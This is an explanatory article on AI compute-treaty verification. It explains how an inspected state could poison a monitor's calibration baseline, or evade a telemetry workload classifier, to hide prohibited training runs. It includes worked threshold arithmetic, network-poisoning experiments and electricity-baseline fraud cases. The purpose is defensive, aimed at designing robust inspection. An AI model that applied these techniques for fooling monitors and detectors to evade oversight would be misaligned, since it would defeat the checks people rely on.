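# Poisoned baselines in AI compute inspection: calibrating a monitor on data the inspected state supplies

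## How a monitor learns what is normal in a data center

A poisoned baseline is a record of a data center's ordinary behavior that the inspected state has manipulated so that a monitor trained on it will miss a later violation. The problem would arise in verifying an international agreement on artificial intelligence, which could limit how much computation a state uses to train AI systems. Inspectors would need to tell, without reading the code, whether the chips in a known data center were being used within the limit. One option is to install meters, record how the site behaves while it complies, and raise an alarm when its behavior changes. But the state can manipulate this record because it decides what its machines do while the meters are recording.

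### What an agreement might permit and forbid

Training gives an AI model its abilities. Chips pass huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measure its errors, and adjust billions of internal numbers to reduce them. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

An agreement could allow inference and restrict large training runs. One goal in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is that no data center carries out a training run above an agreed amount of computation. They chose run size because it sometimes tracks the risk from the resulting system, but they concede that an ideal agreement might rest on something else, such as international approval of a documented safety argument for each system.

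The behavior a monitor should treat as normal depends on whether the rule allows any training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which establishes that the monitored chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed restrictions. Lui considers training verification arguably the technically harder of the two, though it would let some training continue. If the rule allows only inference, any training is a departure from normal. If it allows small training runs, the record of normal behavior has to include some training, and the monitor must then distinguish permitted runs from prohibited ones that may differ only in size.

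The same chips can run both training and inference, and an inspector standing beside a rack cannot see which is in progress. Closing the data center would rule out training, but it would also end the useful inference. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that because the verification tools are not ready, a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification would allow them to reopen.

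No treaty of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention limits on training, and he added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations.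 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

Here, "the host" means the inspected state and the operator of the data center on its territory. "The inspectorate" means the body that checks compliance on behalf of the other parties to the agreement.

### What telemetry can reveal

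Telemetry means readings such as power draw, memory use and network traffic, taken while the chips are running. It appeals to negotiators because a power meter, for example, records how heavily a machine is being used without copying the model, the code or the customers' data.

Training and inference tend to leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in lockstep and exchange the corrections they have computed after each step, so power use and traffic between chips stay high for weeks at a time. Inference for the public follows demand, rising during the working day and falling at night, and the text entering and leaving the building amounts to far less data than the corrections chips exchange in training. An operator who saves up requests and processes them in bulk overnight, however, can run inference at a high, steady power draw much like that of training.

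*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, the meters provide an estimate of the total computation, and the host's declared jobs must add up to that estimate. The inspectorate uses separate, physically secured chips to check that the declarations are accurate.

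The arithmetic behind such accounts is simple:

operations performed = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed in use × time

Suppose 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days. They perform about 5 × 10^24 operations. A host that declared jobs totaling half that figure would have to explain the other half. The inspectorate can check the chip count and the time fairly easily, but it has to infer the share of peak speed from power or some other physical reading. Baker and colleagues list this step among the open research problems. It requires estimating, from a workload and a description of the machines, the best achievable utilization and the physical signature, such as power, that goes with it. Until that problem is solved, an inspectorate has no dependable formula for how much power a compliant site should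 draw, so the obvious substitute is to measure the site itself.

Scher and Thiergart also consider using the same readings more directly, to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. They judge this "likely difficult, given our threat model", which assumes a well-resourced state that is trying to deceive the inspectors. They think it might become feasible if the host granted temporary access to its code. Inspectors would then know which program was running while the meters recorded, which would give them correctly labeled readings from the machines they meant to monitor. Scher and Thiergart also favor physical limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips, which need no learned model of normal behavior.

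### Anomaly detectors and workload classifiers

"Monitor" here means the whole detection system, which consists of the sensors, a model trained on past readings, and a threshold for raising an alarm. The model can be one of two types, which need different data.

To build a workload classifier, engineers record telemetry from many jobs, label each record as training, inference or something else, and fit a model that assigns new readings to one of those groups. The classifier needs examples of both prohibited and permitted activity. It can also fail on a job that resembles none of its examples, because it will still assign that job to one of those groups, sometimes with high confidence.

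An anomaly detector learns only from normal behavior. It summarizes readings from a period of ordinary operation and flags later readings that differ enough from that summary. It doesn't need recordings of violations, which no host will provide, and it can flag forms of cheating that nobody foresaw. But it can't identify the cause of the unusual activity. A new inference product, a failed cooling pump and a secret training run can all trigger it, so an inspector has to find out which one occurred.

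The baseline is the set of measurements that defines normal behavior at a facility. Calibration is the process of fitting the model and the alarm threshold to a particular facility. An anomaly detector depends entirely on its baseline, while a classifier depends on one to the extent that it is adjusted to local conditions.

### Why each facility needs its own data

Data centers differ too much for an inspectorate to calibrate one monitor in its own laboratory and install copies everywhere without some adjustment. Two generations of chips can draw different shares of their rated power (the maximum the equipment is designed to draw) while running the same model. A meter on the building's main supply also counts pumps and chillers, so a hot afternoon raises the reading even when the computation stays the same. Some operators spread jobs evenly over all their machines, while others pack them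 onto a few racks and leave the rest idle. A chatbot whose users live in one time zone produces a strong daily cycle, while a service that processes company documents in bulk produces hardly any.

The number of sites adds to the difficulty. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a prohibited run over several modest facilities, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring. The inspectorate would then have many dissimilar buildings to monitor and could hardly study each one in depth. Training a model on each site's own readings takes less work, and it takes the least work if the host sends in the readings.

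### A monitor with one signal

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a monitor records only one number each hour, the facility's power draw as a percentage of its rated power. Honest inference averages 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Covert training would draw 80 percent.

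Calibration turns the baseline into an alarm level. If the baseline consists of n hourly readings x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the monitor computes

average: m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

standard deviation: s = √( [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / (n − 1) )

threshold: T = m + 3s

Here T = 55 + 3 × 5 = 70. The threshold is the reading above which the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm during honest operation is a false alarm, and a violation that passes without one is a miss. The multiplier 3 is a matter of choice, and any choice exchanges one error for the other. If honest readings follow a bell curve, and readings during training scatter as widely around 80 as honest ones do around 55, then moving the threshold has these effects:

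| Threshold | Standard deviations above average | False alarms in a year of honest operation | Share of training hours missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2 | about 200 | 0.1% |
| 70 | 3 | about 12 | 2.3% |
| 75 | 4 | about 1 every 3 to 4 years | 16% |

With the threshold at 70, the inspectorate would have roughly one unexplained alarm a month to investigate. A week-long training run would set off the alarm in all but about four of its 168 hours. On these assumptions, a run at full power would be very hard to hide from a monitor with an unpoisoned baseline.

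A monitor calibrated at this facility would work badly at a site with a different average. If honest inference there averaged 65 with the same scatter, the threshold of 70 would raise an alarm in almost 16 percent of honest hours, close to four a day, and the inspectorate would soon stop responding. If honest inference averaged 45, the threshold would still be 70, although local calibration would have put it at 60. A host there could add a steady prohibited load of 10 points and set off only about one alarm a month, the same rate as honest operation at the first facility.

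Local data fix both faults if the host has not manipulated them. A host that wants to cheat can use evasion, poisoning, or both. Evasion means disguising a prohibited workload from a detector that has already been trained. The threshold stays at 70, and the host slows its covert training until the facility reads about 66, so the training takes longer. Poisoning means influencing what the detector learns by manipulating its training data. A higher average or a wider scatter in the baseline raises the threshold T by the formula above, and if T rises far enough, the covert training can run at 80 without disguise. A host might prefer poisoning because it is a burden mostly during calibration, while evasion is a burden for as long as the cheating lasts.

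### Several signals at once

A real monitor would track many signals together, and combinations are often more informative than any single reading. When a facility serves the public, its power use and the data traffic in and out of the building rise and fall together, because user requests drive both. Covert training raises power use without adding user traffic. So a combination of readings can be suspicious even when each one looks ordinary.

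A standard way to measure this is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the count of standard deviations to several signals by taking account of how they normally move together. For two signals, with z₁ and z₂ the number of standard deviations by which each departs from its average and r the correlation between them, it is

D = √( (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) )

Suppose the correlation between power and outside traffic is 0.8. On a busy afternoon, both are two standard deviations above average, and the Mahalanobis distance D is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If power is two standard deviations above average and traffic is two below, D is 6.3. Separate alarms on each signal, set at three standard deviations, would not go off in either case, but a joint alarm based on D would detect the second.

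Additional signals make evasion harder, because the host has to keep every reading and every relation between readings within its usual range. They help much less against poisoning, because the correlation of 0.8 comes from the baseline data, just as the averages and standard deviations do. A more elaborate model, such as a neural network that learns to predict the next hour's readings, depends on that data even more. Even with excellent sensors, a sound statistical method and a sensible threshold, a monitor will be unreliable if its first few weeks of data are misleading. The inspectorate therefore also has to decide who should supply that data.

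## How a state can shape the workloads that set its baseline

A host can mislead the monitor without tampering with a sensor. It can supply a shaped baseline, recorded while it ran workloads chosen to make later cheating look normal. Every reading can be accurate and every job lawful, so an inspector who checks the meters and paperwork may find nothing wrong.

### What the host controls during calibration

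The host decides which jobs run. An operator with a backlog of heavy but lawful work, such as converting a document archive or simulating the weather, can run it during the calibration weeks or afterwards. It can also route its chatbot users' requests to another data center for a month, which frees chips for steadier work and reduces network traffic in and out of the building.

The host can also shape the baseline by choosing when to run its workloads. Many monitors learn daily and weekly patterns of activity. A monitor calibrated on quiet nights would flag a training run at three in the morning, but if the host does its heavy work at night during calibration, the monitor learns to treat busy nights as normal.

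The host also labels the jobs. Labels matter most to a workload classifier, but they can also affect an anomaly detector, because an operator may ask the inspectorate to exclude hours it describes as maintenance or equipment failure. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that recognizes only approved types of work. Inspectors would see the relevant code whenever the host introduced a new type, and could review code again if the chips' activity matched no approved pattern. Access to the code should expose a false label, but it would not reveal why the host ran a correctly labeled job in a particular month.

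A host that collects the readings itself can choose which records to hand over. It could measure for a year and submit the four weeks that suit it best, or omit racks with unfavorable readings. The inspectorate can prevent this by installing its own meters that transmit continuously. It needs sealed, authenticated sensors in any case to prevent forged readings, but even with both precautions, the host still chooses which jobs to run.

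### Why the host will know the detector

The host will probably know how the monitor works, though it could shape its baseline by guesswork if it didn't. Because it would be letting foreign instruments into buildings that hold its most valuable models, it would want to confirm that they record only what the agreement allows. If an alarm led to an accusation of cheating, the host would demand to see how the monitor had reached its result, and so would any government asked to support sanctions. Even if the parties agreed to keep the detector secret, the host's intelligence service would have a strong reason to steal it.

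Kerckhoffs' principle is a general rule in security engineering that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, apply it to detectors that learn from data. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher. They are more cautious about assuming that the attacker also knows the training data, since its owners often protect it separately. They warn that it may be too pessimistic to assume an attacker knows the algorithm, the signals and all the data, which would be enough to reconstruct the detector exactly and design the best attack on it.

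A host that supplies the data can run the calibration software on its own computers, try several candidate baselines and record the one that gives the alarm level it wants.

One experiment gives some idea of how much it helps an evader to know how a classifier works. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a workload classifier that uses only the readings Nvidia chips already report. It sorted training, inference and other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and the researchers tested it against 20 families of evasion on nine chip models. Detection fell furthest, to 43 percent, when the evader knew the classifier's internals and used a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When an equally well-informed evader retrained the whole model, detection was still 88 percent. None of these evaders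 could influence the classifier's training data, whereas a host shaping its own baseline could.

Even if the detector is public, the inspectorate can keep secret the dates of its checks and the machines it will sample. It can also draw new dates and machines after each inspection.

### How accurate readings of lawful work can mislead

Lawful jobs can distort a baseline by moving its average, widening its spread, or adding a second cluster of "normal" readings that resembles training. These effects can be seen in the one-signal monitor described earlier, where honest inference averages 55 percent of rated power with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the alarm level is 70 percent, and covert training draws 80 percent.

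Suppose that during calibration the host runs lawful heavy jobs in a fifth of the hours, and that these jobs average 80 with the same scatter of 5. The monitor then computes

average = 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 80 = 60

variance = 5² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (80 − 55)² = 25 + 100 = 125

standard deviation = √125 ≈ 11.2

threshold = 60 + 3 × √125 ≈ 93.5

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Its first term, 25, is the ordinary scatter within each group of hours, and the second, 100, comes from the gap between the two groups. Training at 80 now falls well below the alarm level. Under the honest baseline, a week-long run would have set off an alarm within hours. With the poisoned baseline, if each hour's scatter is independent of the last, it would more likely than not finish without one.

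Of the 23.5-point rise in the threshold, only 5 points come from the higher average, and the rest come from the wider spread. The standard deviation is calculated from the squared distance of each reading from the average, so a modest number of extreme hours can raise it a lot, and the threshold formula then multiplies it by three. Running heavy jobs in just a tenth of the hours, or 67 hours in a four-week calibration, would lift the threshold to 84.5, enough to let about 82 percent of training hours pass. The host may lose little by running these jobs, since they can be useful ones that it would have run at some point anyway.

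A single average is a crude summary of a site that does two kinds of work. A better model might fit two clusters, one centered on 55 and the other on 80, and raise an alarm only if a reading lay more than three standard deviations from both centers. Any reading from 40 to 95 would then pass. Training at 80 also passes under the single-average monitor, but the two-cluster model would score it as entirely typical because 80 is the center of its second cluster.

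Additional signals fail in the same way if the lawful jobs imitate training on each of them. In the earlier example, power and outside traffic had a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that covert training puts power five standard deviations above its average and traffic two below. Its Mahalanobis distance from an honest baseline is then 11.2. Suppose also that the heavy jobs in a fifth of the calibration hours process stored documents and produce the same combination, with the usual scatter around it. The correlation in the baseline changes from 0.8 to about −0.3, and the distance for covert training drops to 2.0, below an alarm level of three.

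The imitation has to resemble training on every signal the monitor uses, and some signals are harder to imitate than others. Almost any steady work can reproduce training's power draw, but traffic between chips is more distinctive. Large scientific simulations also keep thousands of chips working in step and exchanging results, but the size and rhythm of their exchanges may differ from those of training. Extra sensors should therefore be most useful where an agreement allows only inference. If it permits small training runs, the host can fill the calibration period with those instead of imitating training.

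### A test on network traffic

Experimental evidence for attacks of this kind comes from computer networks. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used six months of traffic records from Abilene, an American research network. The records gave a reading every five minutes for 144 flows between pairs of entry and exit points.

The attacked monitor used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It treated those patterns as normal traffic and raised an alarm when the part of a reading they could not account for grew too large.

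The imagined attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic without the monitor noticing. During the week the monitor was learning, the attacker sent junk traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood would take, which made traffic on that route vary more. Principal component analysis builds its normal patterns from the largest variations in the data, so the patterns came to include that route, and less of the later flood fell outside them. As with a shaped baseline, the chaff was real traffic and the readings were true. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify the reports sent to the monitor.

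The researchers trained the monitor on one week of traffic, then simulated about 290,000 floods over the next week, one on every flow in every five-minute interval. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67 percent of them. One simulated attacker could see only the traffic at its own entry point and added junk traffic when that traffic was heavy. It raised the miss rate to 28 percent by increasing average traffic on the affected links by 10 percent. An attacker that knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38 percent with the same increase, and to more than 90 percent with about 30 percent extra traffic.

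Rubinstein and colleagues call the all-knowing attacker unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method. They add that so much chaff would probably attract attention. Both reservations are weaker in a data center. The host knows its own workloads, plans its future ones, and can cancel or postpone jobs, whereas the simulated attacker could only add to others' traffic. Heavy use during calibration also wouldn't look suspicious if the inspectorate had no earlier record to compare it with. The percentages come from one network and one detector and don't apply to chips and power meters, but the host's position is closer to that of the all-knowing attacker. The experiments also covered gradual poisoning, in which the attacker adds more chaff each week while the monitor keeps relearning.

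Their defense, ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure that extreme readings barely affect. It is the median distance of the readings from their own median, where a median is the middle value in a sorted list. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm level with a formula that allows for more extreme readings than a bell curve would. For any given amount of chaff, the attacker succeeded about half as often as against the original monitor, which would cut a miss rate of 28 percent to roughly 14. On unpoisoned data, the two monitors did about equally well.

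### Why robust statistics needs an honest majority

Methods of this kind belong to robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. An inspectorate could build the one-signal monitor the same way, using the median instead of the average, and 1.48 times the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. The multiplier makes the two measures of spread agree when readings follow a bell curve. The table compares the two monitors as the host increases the share of heavy hours in its baseline.

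| Share of baseline hours at 80 | Threshold using average and standard deviation | Threshold using medians | Training hours missed by the median-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 2% |
| 10% | 84.5 | 73 | 8% |
| 20% | 93.5 | 77 | 30% |
| 30% | 100 | 85 | 86% |
| 40% | 105 | 102 | practically all |

When a fifth of the hours are heavy, switching to the median-based monitor is well worthwhile, because it would raise an alarm in 70 percent of training hours and detect every long run. But the host can respond by running more heavy jobs. When 40 percent of the hours are heavy, the threshold exceeds the facility's rated power, so the alarm could never sound in normal use.

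Robust statistics assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that most of the data comes from a well-behaved source and only a fraction from an unknown source, which the method treats as hostile. This assumption is the weakness here, though it is reasonable in many security problems. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of a widely used type of classifier, considers an attacker who usually can't access an existing training database but can add to it, for example by leaving malware samples where researchers will collect them. Other people supply the rest of the data, and the defender can hope that most of them are honest.

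An attacker who controls half of the data can push even the best robust estimates arbitrarily far. In a data center the host supplies all of the data, so there is no honest majority for the median to represent, and an outlier is any reading that differs from most of what the host chose to record. If heavy jobs filled two thirds of the calibration period, a robust method would treat ordinary inference as the outliers and give it less weight.

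Huang and colleagues also observe that outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, so they model attackers who are limited to that. Their model excludes insiders who alter the examples of normal behavior, a case they leave to future work. An inspected state is such an insider, so much of the reassurance in this research does not apply to it.

### Honest and dishonest states can supply the same data

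Better statistics can't solve this problem, because the readings may not contain the information the inspectorate needs. Two states could have baselines that both show heavy use in a fifth of the hours. In the first, a company processes medical records in bulk every night and will continue to do so. The second state runs the same software on the same schedule during the calibration month, but intends to replace it with covert training afterwards. The meters record the same readings in both states, so any calculation on them will give the same result, and the inspectorate can't reject the second baseline without also rejecting the first.

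Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data do not determine which of two explanations is true, however much data there is. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, puts it in one line:

odds of cheating after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if the host plans to cheat ÷ probability of the data if it is honest)

When both kinds of host are equally likely to produce the data, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. A longer calibration period or a finer meter would not help, because a patient cheater would run the same jobs as an honest state until calibration ended and would differ only in what it planned to do afterward.

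It may be that few honest data centers look like this, in which case the fraction is greater than 1, and an inspectorate that knows this should use it. But it can learn how common a pattern is among honest operators only from other facilities, not from the baseline under examination. A host that expects the comparison will also pick a pattern that many honest operators share. This limits a cheating host to workloads that an honest operator might plausibly run, and the more the inspectorate knows about honest operators, the fewer of those workloads will also hide a large training run.

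An agreement might instead forbid heavy jobs during calibration. The company with the medical records would then get an alarm level of 70, and once it resumed its normal work it would set off about 33 alarms a week. The inspectorate would then have to decide whether to raise the company's threshold, so the ban would only postpone the original question. The same ambiguity affects changes over time. Rubinstein and colleagues note that a learning monitor can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning.

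### Two paper mills and their electricity baselines

Companies have shaped baselines in this way for money. In 2007 two paper mills in Maine, Rumford and Lincoln, joined a program in which ISO New England, the regional grid operator, paid large customers to use less grid electricity at busy times. The operator measured each customer's savings against a baseline, which was the customer's average use in each hour of the first five business days after enrollment. A high baseline made ordinary consumption look like a saving. The incentive is the same in a data center, where a high baseline makes excessive consumption look ordinary.

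Both mills had their own generators, which reduced the electricity they took from the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, accused the mills of turning those generators down while the operator measured their baselines, then returning them to normal output. The meters correctly recorded the extra electricity the mills bought. The mills then offered a reduction almost every working day at the lowest price the program allowed. Days with an accepted offer did not count toward the rolling average, so the inflated baselines stayed largely in place for about six months.

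The sums below come from FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled the Rumford case, and FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), which concerns Lincoln.

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the mill's own generation during measured hours | 30–40 megawatts | 3 megawatts |
| Cost of replacement power over five days | $120,000 | about $10,000 |
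| Program payments the mill received | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Civil penalty, in addition to repayment | $10 million | $5 million |

Rumford expected to recover its outlay within a week. Lincoln's first day in the program brought in $5,015, about half the cost of its five days of shaping, although an intermediary kept a share of the payment.

Richard Silkman, an energy consultant, had proposed the plan to Rumford. The mill's senior managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, and he and his firm told them it was. Rumford later admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million in place of the full penalty and repayment. FERC also assessed penalties of $7.5 million on the firm and $1.25 million on Silkman, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand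 Response Program* (2013).

Lincoln contested the charge, and an inspected state could make most of the same arguments. Lincoln argued that no rule defined "normal" operation or explained how to treat a generator on the site. It said it did not consider the generator reliable, so a baseline without the generator was a fair forecast of future use. It also pointed out that the grid operator and the intermediary both had its meter data and had never told it that anything was wrong.

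FERC replied that the procedure only required a customer to run its plant as usual, and that conduct can be fraudulent even if no specific rule prohibits it. On reliability, its enforcement staff pointed out that in the 15 months or so before enrollment, the generator had only five outages that were not due to mill downtime or a scheduled overhaul. FERC also noted that Lincoln cut its output by 3 megawatts shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. each day and restored it after 6 p.m., even though generating power was cheaper than buying it. FERC found no legitimate purpose for reducing output only during those hours. It also had evidence that Lincoln had checked with the intermediary that accepted offers would freeze its baseline.

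Almost all of this evidence came from fuel costs, maintenance records, correspondence and sworn testimony rather than from the baseline readings. The one clue in the meter data was the daily jump in grid use from about 16 to 19 megawatts as the measured hours began. A more careful mill could have removed it by keeping the generator turned down all night too. At similar prices, that would have cost a little over twice as much, still a small fraction of what Lincoln received.

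The case also took until 2016 to settle, almost nine years after the five days in question. FERC opened its investigation in March 2008, after a referral from the grid operator's own market monitors, and imposed the penalty in August 2013. Lincoln did not pay, and FERC went to court to enforce the order. The mill had entered bankruptcy by the time the two sides settled, in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Lincoln, too, admitted the facts without admitting or denying fraud, and agreed that FERC could claim the money from its remaining assets.

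FERC could rely on a general prohibition on fraud, and it could question the mill's managers under oath. An inspectorate would have comparable powers over a foreign data center only if the host had accepted them in the treaty. Without those powers, it might have little more than the meter readings to answer arguments like Lincoln's.

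## Reference data measured outside the inspected facility

Like FERC, an inspectorate can look for evidence beyond the host's meter readings, and it can start before it enters a data center. It can run known workloads on machines the host does not control, record the telemetry, and use it as reference data. The monitor then learns to recognize training from examples the host did not help choose.

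Suppose the inspectorate's laboratory has recorded inference at an average of 55 percent of rated power and training at 80 percent, both with a standard deviation of 5 points. The inspectorate could set the one-signal monitor's threshold halfway between them, at 67.5 percent, without using any data from the host. If the facility behaves like the laboratory, the monitor misses about 0.6 percent of training hours. Heavy jobs during calibration, which raised the threshold to 93.5 percent in the earlier example, cannot change this threshold.

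The same workload may read systematically higher or lower at the facility than in the laboratory, and measuring this difference, called the site offset, requires work on site. If readings at the facility are 10 points lower, training averages 70 and the monitor misses 31 percent of training hours. If they are 10 points higher, honest inference sets off the alarm in 31 percent of hours.

### The alternative of recording on the host's chips

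Inspectors could avoid the offset by recording permitted work on the same chips they will later monitor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200, a datacenter chip, with a probe clamped around its power cable. An anomaly detector learned from recordings of inference and idling, the only activities the operator had declared. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways.

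Kimpson then contaminated the recordings, as a cheating host would. The detector's alarm level was the score that 95 percent of its 340 calibration windows fell below. Adding 18 windows recorded during training, about 5 percent of the enlarged set, raised the alarm level into the range of training scores. The detector then caught none of the training in one disguised run, where training shared the chip with inference. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work than before, so nothing would have warned the inspectors.

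An inspectorate with its own recordings or programs can test for such failures. Kimpson suggests a positive control, in which inspectors give the monitor work they know to be training and check that it raises an alarm. The control exposed a monitor with an incomplete baseline, which flagged only 0.17 percent of known training. It did not expose the monitor calibrated on contaminated data, which missed the disguised run but still flagged more than 99.66 percent of ordinary training. The controls therefore have to include disguised training, and the inspectorate must build the disguises beforehand.

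### What the reference must contain

The reference data should cover every chip model in the facilities under inspection, including models that only the host's industry makes. It should also cover clusters of different sizes, because a large training run produces traffic between machines that measurements of a single machine would miss.

The most important permitted workloads to include in the reference data are those that resemble training, such as overnight document processing and large scientific simulations. A classifier built without examples of them will produce false alarms. If the agreement allows small training runs, the reference data needs to include runs on both sides of the limit.

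The reference data should also include recordings of prohibited training, both undisguised and disguised. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 recordings of undisguised work on a single H200, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on undisguised work from models it had not been trained on. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small training updates into a stream of inference. A classifier trained on every disguise, but not on the model in question, detected it 86 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 88 percent for a classifier trained on the model but not the disguise. An inspectorate with a limited budget should probably record new disguises before new models.

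Each recording needs a record of the program and its settings, the chip and its firmware, the cooling, the sensor, the sampling rate and the date. Without this record, nobody can test a classifier fairly, because if pieces of the same run turn up in both the training data and the test data, the classifier can score well by recognizing the run instead of the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp reloaded the model before each of ten repeat recordings so that the chip's previous state would not affect all ten in the same way. Kimpson recorded the data for development, testing and calibration on different days.

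Small inconsistencies would matter more in a treaty than they do in research. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, reports 162 distinct workloads in its text, but the categories in its table add up to 149. The discrepancy barely affects the findings, but a host disputing an alarm would bring it up.

### Who could produce it

| Producer | What it could offer | Likely objection |
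|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate | Recordings made to order, including disguised training | The host may suspect that its rivals picked examples likely to incriminate it |
| Third states | Large public computers running well-documented jobs | Either side may regard the state as the other's ally |
| Chip makers | Every model they sell, and the best knowledge of how it behaves | A maker answers to its own government |
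| A joint laboratory | Recordings that both sides watch being made | Each side may fear exposing its chips or its methods of detection |

A Chinese host would have reason to doubt reference data from Nvidia, and American inspectors would doubt data from Huawei. Independent sensors reduce the dependence on the chip maker. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory behavior without relying on trusted firmware or the maker's own counters. Rahman's planned follow-up project, described on the funding site Manifund, would add a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors to a rig of six chips, because software on the monitored machine could forge the chips' own readings.

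Third states could supply reference data from large training runs. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model with published training data. If such a run were recorded, outsiders could check its history, which a private laboratory is unlikely to allow.

A joint laboratory would be slow to set up, but it has the best chance of producing data that both sides accept. Kimpson's work is a small-scale example of how one party can check another's reference. Kimpson made 300 new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design and fitted the same kind of classifier. Both studies used an instrumented H200 hosted by Amodo Design. The new classifier scored 0.933 and the original 0.955, where 1 is perfect, although the two tests were not identical. Two governments could each record the same published list of workloads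 on their own machines and then investigate only the results that differed.

Publishing the reference would help a host design its evasion, but the help may be modest because the host will probably learn how the detector works anyway. The inspectorate could still withhold some of its disguised runs and use them only to test monitors.

### The nearest existing corpus

Rahman and Tajdari's corpus comes closest to what an inspectorate would need. They made 1,404 runs on six datacenter and three consumer models of Nvidia chip, using machines with up to eight chips. Once a second they recorded nine readings that the chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the computer.

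| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image classifiers; language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training slowed, padded with idle time or mixed with other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idling |

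They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then classified the windows with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, here 400, each built on a different sample of the data. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. It recognized 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training.

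That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable if an inspector had to check every flagged window. A site with 5,000 chips produces 14.4 million 30-second windows a day, and 3.06 percent of them is about 440,000. A real monitor would combine many windows before raising an alarm, and it could require stronger evidence for each flag, although it would then miss more training. Combining windows works well when the errors are scattered at random, but badly when they come from one lawful job that resembles training, because the monitor will keep flagging that job for as long as it runs.

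### Transfer to unfamiliar chips

A reference is of little use if it only describes the machines that produced it. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the classifier worked on GPU models it had not been trained on (a GPU is the type of chip used for most AI work). They trained it on eight of the nine GPU models, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each had been left out once. Accuracy was 100 percent on eight models and 99.80 percent on the B200, the newest datacenter chip in the set.

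These scores are higher than those of classifiers trained only on data from the tested model. For a laptop chip, the RTX 4050, accuracy was 95.14 percent with its own data and 100 percent with data from the other eight models. Training on a variety of chips seems to help more than training on the exact model. The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the researchers ran many of the same jobs on several models, so the training data often included the same job run on another chip. When they held out a whole undisguised workload instead, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

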